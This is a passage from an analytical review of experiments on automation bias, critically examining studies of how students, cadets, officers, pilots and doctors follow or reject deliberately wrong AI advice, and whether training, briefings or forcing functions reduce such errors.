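Most people in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that this accounts for much of the reported automation bias. Of the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks and aim to finish many of them quickly. These studies asked questions in which the workers had no stake, such as whether a criminal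 would reoffend. Two more studies gave people with relevant expertise work unlike their own. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker bias, and the four studies that found none also tested experts on their own kind of task.

The pattern is suggestive, but the counts are small and inconsistent. The groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice. Experts and online workers also differ in what they know, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

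Shaw and Nave's third experiment gets closer to testing motivation. Half of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Both changes are improvements in calibrated reliance, and they support the view that some deference is just lack of effort. But the group given money and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which gave people a chance to discover how often the assistant was wrong.

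Motivated participants also solved far more puzzles without AI, 64.2% compared with 42.4% in the unpaid group. When the assistant was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5%, about 19 points below their unaided score, while the unpaid group lost about 12 points. Bonuses and feedback made people more accurate but did not reduce how far their scores fell below their unaided level when the assistant was wrong.

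Effort matters in other tasks too. In an annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct them.

Lack of motivation cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were doing their own kind of task and their accuracy still fell steeply when the suggestions were wrong. Similarly, the pilots shut down engines in a simulator built to resemble their workplace. But neither group had a real patient or passenger to worry about, so they may have been less motivated than at work. Experimenters cannot ethically rule this out, since they would have to give doctors false advice about people awaiting treatment.

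### Frequent errors and short sessions

Participants in these experiments saw errors far more often than the user of a good system would. The cockpit aid failed on 12% of events, the suggested mammogram grades were wrong in 30% of the main set, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Researchers need frequent errors because they have only about an hour to count responses to them. If people overlook rare errors more easily, as the research on reliability and watchkeeping suggests, the experiments may understate the share of errors that go uncaught at work. They may also overstate it, since a hospital has second readers and further tests that can catch what one radiologist misses.

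These experiments also cannot show how much harm deference does in practice. That depends partly on how often a system errs with real patients, which the experiments cannot measure because the experimenters invent the errors.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the work on cognitive surrender has significant implications for anyone who manages people. Shaw and Nave are more careful, noting that they tested one kind of reasoning in a single session, whereas people at work use an AI system repeatedly and learn from what happens. With practice, people might learn where the system fails, or they might stop checking its answers after a long run of good ones.

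There is some evidence that bad advice can keep affecting people's decisions after it stops. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified stimuli with help from an AI system that made systematic errors, and then without it. In one experiment, they kept making the system's errors at the same rate after it was removed, and extended them to ambiguous cases. Staff at a hospital that switches off a faulty system might therefore keep making the same mistakes, though such a short experiment cannot show for how long.

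## Survey experiments with cadets and officers

The laboratory experiments tested students, pilots, radiologists and online workers, but not soldiers. Political scientists have tried to fill this gap with survey experiments, in which people do a short task or judge imaginary situations while researchers vary the details at random. Surveys can reach thousands of people, and groups that rarely visit a laboratory, such as senior officers.

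### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the job at the air-defence console. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features, and practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features partly or completely hidden. After most of their answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

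Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined a two-question quiz, how much people had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners rely on it too much, and people who know it well can judge when to check it.

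However, changing an answer doesn't always show too much reliance on the AI, because the advice was right about half the time and many of the changes corrected a mistake. Participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept a second opinion, especially from a system described as thoroughly tested.

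Another of the researchers' analyses comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. Among participants who had done badly in practice, it compares changes that corrected an error with changes that introduced one. Around half of the changes were corrections among those with little AI background, as expected from guessing, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This is some evidence that people who know more about AI are better at telling its good advice from its bad advice, which the curve cannot show.

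The estimate for experts is also based on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, the average background score was 0.23, and nobody scored above about 0.9. The model's published coefficients produce the 16% figure only at a score of 1, which no participant reached. At 0.9 they give about 19%, close to the novices' 20%. The peak's location is also uncertain, since the raw averages peak at a score of around 0.22 and the model at about 0.42. The rise from novices to people with some background is therefore better supported than the low rate among experts.

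Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI, and who probably differed in other ways as well. They did not teach anyone about AI, so the curve also does not show that a short course would make soldiers defer more.

### Cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the young civilians in 9.0%. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

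The adjusted rates are twice as high because they have a different denominator. Both pairs of figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The first pair is the number of times participants followed wrong advice divided by all easier rounds with an AI adviser, which gives 20 out of 516 for the cadets and 143 out of 1,592 for the civilians. But the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so this error was impossible in them. The adjusted figures come from a regression on only the easier rounds with wrong advice. Halving the first denominators gives about 7.8% and 18.0%, so the regression adjustment changed the rates very little.

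The second pair better describes how people respond to a machine's mistakes. The cadets' rate is also imprecise because it is based on only about 20 errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. Still, the intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (These rates are about half those in the paper's descriptive tables, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why.) Tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong in this experiment, so giving more weight to a tested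 adviser, though sensible, could not help.

### Did military education cause the gap?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that education and training can reduce some of the biases in how people use decision-support systems. They acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference between the two groups, which also differed in many other ways.

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
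| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | 1 | 9 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| AI knowledge score (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The difference in practice scores may matter most. The civilians scored barely better than chance, while the cadets could usually identify the aircraft themselves. A cadet who recognizes a friendly wing shape has grounds to reject an AI's "enemy" label, regardless of what she has learned about automation. In the larger survey, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

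The regression adjusted for practice score and showed no clear link between the score and following wrong advice. This does not rule out skill as a factor, because skill affects this measure in two opposite ways. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only participants whose first answer was right, since the others already agree with it. Skilled participants therefore have more opportunities to be misled but also better reasons to resist, and the two effects could cancel out. The practice score is also a crude measure of ability because it is based on only five rounds.

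The cadets were about as reluctant to take advice from people as from AI. They changed their answers in 6.5% of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human analyst, while the civilians did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. If lessons about AI had caused the gap between cadets and civilians, it would probably be much wider for AI advice than for human advice. The similar gaps fit better with the cadets being more confident in their own answers, or trying harder.

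The cadets may well have tried harder. Of the 529 invited, 45% took part, for a tiny bonus in a compulsory course, and they expected to use such systems in their careers. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, money and feedback alone made people reject wrong answers about twice as often, so a difference in motivation could explain a good part of the gap. West Point also selects its students, and some of them might have resisted bad advice just as well before they arrived.

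The surveys were also conducted three years apart. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a fluent wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. That exposure could also have changed how much the cadets relied on AI.

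The evidence on AI knowledge does little to support the education theory. Participants with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the regression controlled for group, although there were so few errors that the study could have missed a modest effect. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along the knowledge curve, towards accurate calibration. But their average background score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of switching in Horowitz and Kahn's model. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the later study changed how it weighted the quiz and added a question about degree subject.

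A more convincing study would follow cadets from their first year, or compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Random assignment to training would be better still, and some experiments on resisting wrong advice used it. The West Point comparison shows that a survey of young civilians can overstate how readily future officers will accept a machine's wrong label, but it is much weaker evidence about what an army should teach those officers.

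### Counting agreement as rejection

The study's figures on algorithm aversion have a more basic problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and that both groups did this far more often than they followed incorrect advice. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

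These percentages probably include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. The paper describes the analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so there should have been about 262 contradictions for the cadets and 780 for the civilians. The paper's totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to the 524 and 1,560 expected if the researchers counted every easier round with an AI adviser, including those in which it agreed with the participant.

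Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. If a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer, their method counts her as rejecting correct advice. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score 0% for automation bias and about 50% for algorithm aversion. The reported rates of 44% and 45% are not far below that 50%.

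The practice scores can be used to estimate roughly how many rejections were really agreement. If people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, and half the advice was right, about 199 of the cadets' 229 supposed rejections and 414 of the civilians' 718 came from people who had already given the right answer. Cadets would then have rejected roughly half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians about 80%. On these figures, the cadets were less averse to algorithms than the civilians, as the researchers had originally predicted.

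However, the estimate is too uncertain to replace the published result. The same arithmetic implies that civilians switched to wrong advice in about 35% of the cases where it contradicted their first answer, but to right advice in only about 20%. People who were nearly guessing had no obvious reason to prefer wrong advice, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. A breakdown by first answer would settle the matter, but the paper's appendix doesn't include one.

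Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It can also count people who already agreed with the advice and so did not reject it. Until the researchers publish the counts by first answer, the study cannot show whether cadets and civilians differ in algorithm aversion, or whether aversion is more common than automation bias. The figures for following wrong advice are more reliable, because they include only participants who changed a correct answer.

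*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers also found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

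According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts. If so, "aversion" here means trusting a machine less than a person, which is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable. The result is still evidence against the idea that military personnel defer to machines by habit. But refusing to approve a strike that would kill many civilians can be good judgement, and soldiers have more reason to be careful and less reason to hurry in an experiment than in a war.

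### Stated trust and actual reliance

People's stated trust in AI can be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet followed its wrong advice less than half as often. Across both groups, these scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The groups' overall scores were close, but their answers to individual questions differed. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but more of them rejected than accepted the claim that AI is generally more accurate than humans, by a margin of 7 percentage points. Among civilians, more accepted the claim than rejected it, by 27 points.

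Lushenko and Sparrow had earlier surveyed cadets' opinions in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), questioning the common assumption that young soldiers will readily trust AI. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the cadets trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it. They distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders on strategy, and did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. Their opinions about which systems an army should have do not show whether they would notice that a system had mislabelled an airliner.

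In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant rates several imaginary cases. The cases' features vary independently, so the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the rating. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a powerful adversary. Nine features varied, including the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died and soldiers survived as a result. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range of 0 to 1.

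Civilian deaths had the largest effect: trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most deaths than when it caused at most two. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between people and the system, though officers also preferred shared control to fully manual operation. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did which other countries had adopted it.

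Some of the officers' comments were less conditional. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer who acted on that belief at an air-defence console might reject a great deal of correct advice. But the experiment gave participants no recommendations to accept or reject, so its results cannot show how often these officers would reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. They also rated the technology knowing how it had performed, including how many people it had killed, which an officer deciding whether to fire does not know.

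Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers have reservations about AI, but people with reservations can still defer. For example, nearly all the pilots who received a false fire message in the simulator broke a rule that they endorsed afterwards. Lushenko also presents his study as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenario described a technology that the army was already using in a war, so applying the results to strategic decisions depends on his assumption that officers judge AI similarly at every level.

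In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. When a senior officer does so, the soldier at the console has to decide whether to believe each label the system produces.

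## Experiments that trained people to resist wrong advice

Experimenters can isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning people to different types of training and then giving everyone the same wrong advice. The West Point comparison could not isolate this effect.

### A lesson on automation bias

Skitka reused the simulated cockpit from the 1999 experiment, with its imperfect monitoring aid, to compare three briefings. The 144 students flew four short flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts. All the students received the earlier experiment's warning that the aid could fail. The researchers also told some students that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges and map, and told the others that they must. Some of those who had to check also received a short lesson on automation bias, which covered people's tendency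 to rely too much on such aids, omission and commission errors, and how to avoid these errors. Everyone then practised for five minutes.

| Briefing | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students can check the prompts | 3.84 |
| Students must check every prompt | 3.31 |
| Students must check every prompt, with a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

Students who had the lesson made about a third fewer commission errors than those who had the ordinary briefing. The lesson also covered omission errors, but these showed no clear difference between briefings. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusion when they published the experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

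The evidence that the lesson beat both of the other briefings is weaker than it looks. Skitka reports a test statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the briefings, but recalculating it from the averages and standard deviations in the same report gives about 3.8. (The larger number is close to an intermediate value in the calculation, so it may be a slip.) On the recalculated figures, the lesson's improvement over the ordinary briefing is still unlikely to be chance, but its advantage over only telling students that they must check could well be. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from learning about automation bias and how much from a firm order to check.

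The lesson may have helped with only one type of error because a student who has resolved to verify every prompt gets a reminder each time one appears, even if it is wrong. When the aid misses an event, no prompt appears, so she can catch the event only by watching the gauges throughout the flight while also steering. Similarly, a soldier at an air-defence console can make a habit of checking each "hostile" label, but she has to keep searching the whole screen to find an attacker that the software has not labelled. Skitka did not test this explanation, though it fits the attention theory.

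The co-pilots made no difference to either kind of error. The researchers had told them to help watch the instruments, but had also given them 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. In a parallel NASA study with professional pilots, two-person crews also showed automation bias. That study included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

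### Practising with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that a machine can fail with also letting them see it fail. The participants were 24 engineering students in Berlin, one of whom the researchers later excluded for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally regulated oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically. Sometimes a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and an automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record one reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appeared at random.

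The students spent four hours on the first day learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected so that they noticed the misses.

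The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice this fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two of the 23 students seem to be missing from the comparison. Even with such small groups, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

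The gap almost disappeared when the aid missed another fault a little later. 22% of the warned students overlooked it, compared with 18% of those with experience. By then the warned students had met a missed alarm in the test itself, which apparently had the same effect on them as the earlier training had on the others. They probably didn't improve just because the later fault was easier to spot, since the error rate of the students with experience stayed the same.

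The training also made students search more actively for trouble when no alarm was showing, which they need to do to catch an unannounced fault. In the two minutes before a fault, students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others.

Practising with missed alarms did not make the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. However, each group had only 11 or 12 students, and each student received only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 30 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that practising with missed alarms reduces omission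 errors, but weak evidence that it does not affect commission errors.

### Learning only the failure one has met

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that did the reverse. The aid gave some participants false diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. They did not look up more readings while the aid reported that all was well, although this second result came from an exploratory analysis.

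The two experiments suggest that people may learn to catch only the failure they have practised. In the air-defence example, a soldier who trains with attackers that the software fails to flag would learn to search the radar screen, but she might still accept a wrong "hostile" label without looking at the transponder signal. If her training consisted of wrong labels, she would check labels more carefully but might assume there is no attacker when the software flags nothing.

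The students whose aid missed two alarms in ten had evidence that its alarms were unreliable, but every diagnosis they saw in training was correct. They sensibly checked alarms more but not diagnoses, which is close to the standard of calibrated reliance. Bahner and colleagues regard the ability to distinguish between a system's functions as desirable, and conclude that training should include failures of each function.

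That is feasible for a life-support aid that only raises alarms and diagnoses faults. A language model that answers questions about law, medicine and computer code can fail in far more ways, and a trainer can show only a few of them. If people learn one failure at a time, such training will not prepare them for mistakes the trainer did not think of.

Not all results fit this pattern. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one part of a system could spread to other parts, which would make training with a single failure more broadly useful. The pattern also doesn't explain why Skitka's students improved on only one kind of failure, since they learned about both and their practice wasn't designed to include either. The effort needed to catch an error may matter, as well as whether people have seen a similar one.

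### An early failure and its effect on trust

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a larger group, 88 engineering students, to find out how long the effect of a failure lasts. The students first practised for about four hours without an aid, and on another day had to pass a 45-minute skills test. On the third day the researchers introduced the aid, said it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told the students always to check its diagnoses.

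For half the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, over half an hour or two hours, and a wrong one at the end. The other students followed the same schedule without the early failure. The table shows how many in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
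|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both schedules together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure seems to have reduced commission errors by about three quarters, even though both groups had heard the same warning. But the numbers are small. If one more student with earlier experience had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

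The evidence that the protection lasts is weaker still. Nearly all of the difference comes from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the early failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had experienced the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three who had not. The researchers found no clear effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors they could easily have missed an effect.

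Reichenbach and colleagues base their claim of a lasting effect mainly on how much the students checked. Over the two-hour session, students who had experienced an early failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference did not shrink with time. Neither group became noticeably more complacent as the aid continued to be right, although the attention theory predicts that they would. Two hours may be too short for such a habit to form.

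Students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while their checking stayed at the higher level. Bainbridge had worried that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting a system. Trust did fall here, but the students kept using the aid and took no longer to accept or reject its diagnoses. Trainers might therefore be able to increase checking without a permanent loss of trust.

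Far fewer students followed wrong advice in this experiment than in the one with missed alarms, where 74% did. This may be partly because all the students in this one had passed a test of finding faults without help. That would fit the results for the cadets, who could identify aircraft by themselves and seldom followed wrong advice. But the two Berlin experiments also used different versions of the simulator and the aid, so we cannot tell from comparing them how much the students' own skill contributed.

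### Checking without taking in the answer

The Berlin experiments show that people may miss an error even when they look at the evidence. Of the 11 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other five had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Most training in resisting wrong advice aims to make people check more, on the assumption that they will notice an error when they do.

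The researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the reading they had opened showed it was much too low. Only one student followed the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he could not give a clear reason.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes another experiment, with 56 students, in which this was even more common. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had checked all the necessary information. The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent the same time per reading as when the aid was right. They seem to have clicked through the checks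 as they had learned to do, without comparing the readings with the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The memory questions are not conclusive evidence for it, because people who notice a contradiction have more reason to remember the reading, but the timing data also support this interpretation. If it is right, telling students to open every reading is poor training, because they can do so and still miss the error. They would also need to practise stating what the readings should show if the diagnosis is correct, and then deciding whether they do.

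Drivers on a Volvo test track made a similar mistake with a real car. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable but imperfect automated driving system for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag on the road ahead. Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

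The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limitations and their responsibility to supervise it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed did not understand in time that they needed to act. A driver may know that the car sometimes fails to brake for an obstacle, but she still has to realise within seconds that it will not brake for this one. The crash rate shows that knowing about a limitation and watching the road are not enough, but it does not by itself show how much the instructions helped, since more drivers might have crashed without them.

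### Doctors with AI training

The Berlin aid gave short diagnoses that students could compare with a few readings, whereas a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

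Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. Half the doctors received only sound recommendations, while the others received deliberate errors in three of their six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had received 20 hours of training, far more than Skitka's students.

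The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and the researchers randomised the advice instead. It also had no group working unaided, so the difference in scores between its two groups could come from wrong recommendations harming doctors, correct ones helping them, or both. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to assign some doctors to it at random, then give trained and untrained doctors the same mix of right and wrong recommendations.

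### Reduced or prevented

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results seem to conflict with that conclusion unless "prevented" means "eliminated". Skitka's students still followed 43% of the wrong prompts after the lesson on automation bias, and almost a fifth of the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms overlooked the next one.

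Only one group made no errors. Its 22 students saw a wrong diagnosis after an early failure and five correct diagnoses. With so few students, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

The experiments contradict the 2010 sentence if it means that training makes no useful difference. Manzey probably did not mean this, because he had already published the experiment with missed alarms, and he and his colleagues had called the experience of failures in training "an effective countermeasure". The difference between "reduced" and "prevented" therefore largely reconciles the two positions, and anyone who quotes the 2010 sentence as a reason not to train operators is misreading it.

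Even on the narrower reading, "cannot" is stronger than the evidence supports. The trainees in the randomised experiments had a few minutes of briefing or a few hours of practice, and faced only one or two failures. These experiments don't show what months of simulator training with many different failures would achieve. The evidence better supports the word "instructions". In each of the Berlin comparisons, all the students were told that the aid could make mistakes, but those who had also seen it make mistakes did better than the rest.

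For a commander, the size of the reduction matters more than whether it counts as prevention. If a briefing lowers the share of wrong labels that soldiers follow from 64% to 43%, as the students' prompts did, it takes little effort and is worth giving. But soldiers who still follow 43% of wrong labels are not a dependable safeguard against shooting down an airliner.

### The missing measurement of rejected good advice

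Training could also make people reject correct advice. Neither Skitka nor the Berlin researchers report how often their trainees did this, so their results don't show whether training produced calibrated reliance, which requires accepting correct advice as well as rejecting wrong advice.

The omission could change the verdict on a training course. Suppose that software labels 1,000 aircraft and gets 50 wrong. If the briefing had the same effect on a soldier as on Skitka's students, she would correct about 10 more wrong labels. But if it also made her reject 10 more of the 950 right ones, an increase of about one percentage point, her overall accuracy would not improve. An experiment with a few dozen trainees, each seeing a few dozen pieces of advice, would be unlikely to detect so small a change. The army might accept the extra rejections if the corrected labels prevented attacks on airliners,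 but it would need to know how many extra rejections there were.

In the laboratory tasks this risk was probably small. The cockpit gauges were always right, so a student who read them properly had no reason to reject a correct prompt, and the main drawback of checking was the time it took. The evidence at an air-defence console is more ambiguous. An attacker can imitate an airliner's flight path, and an airliner with a broken transponder can look suspicious. A soldier who has just learned to doubt the software may take such signals as proof that the software is wrong. In Berlin, trust fell sharply after a single failure, so researchers should measure this risk, particularly before trust recovers.

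All of the randomised comparisons used students, and the ones that exposed people to failures came from one laboratory using one type of simulator. The comparisons also tested people soon after training, but an army needs the effect to last for months. Skitka's students began their flights straight after five minutes of practice, and the Berlin students received the final wrong diagnosis within about two hours. The longest run of correct advice between failures in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment was 20 diagnoses, whereas a soldier whose software labels 99.9% of aircraft correctly sees about a thousand labels between errors.

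## Experiments with displays, procedures and accountability

An organisation can also change the task instead of training the operator. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still missed the error, and a different display or procedure might have made them compare the readings with the diagnosis. Such a change does not depend on operators remembering their training, but it usually adds time to every case, including the great majority in which the machine is right.

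### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Doctors and pilots used such steps before AI, including checklists and pauses to rule out another diagnosis. The idea draws on dual-process theory, according to which people make most judgements quickly, by habit, and reason slowly only when prompted. People who work with a machine form a general opinion of how good it is and rely on that opinion instead of examining each recommendation. An interruption might prompt them to examine the recommendation itself.

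In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A third comparison group worked without AI.

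| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by a quarter, and none of them did clearly better than the others. But on the meals with wrong suggestions, people who had to think first still did much worse than people who never saw a suggestion.

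Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also made less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion immediately, and in about 67% with a forcing function. In 1,000 meals, forcing would therefore gain about 48 right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about 37 where it was right. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would gain about 10 and lose about 48. Forcing would then help overall only if accepting the AI's wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting its right advice.

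Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, though participants' ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but rated their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among the half of participants who scored higher on a short questionnaire about enjoying demanding thinking.

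The researchers conclude that the half of participants who enjoyed thinking also benefited most. This holds on the stricter measure, which required the best substitute as well as the right ingredient. But on meals the AI got wrong, both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

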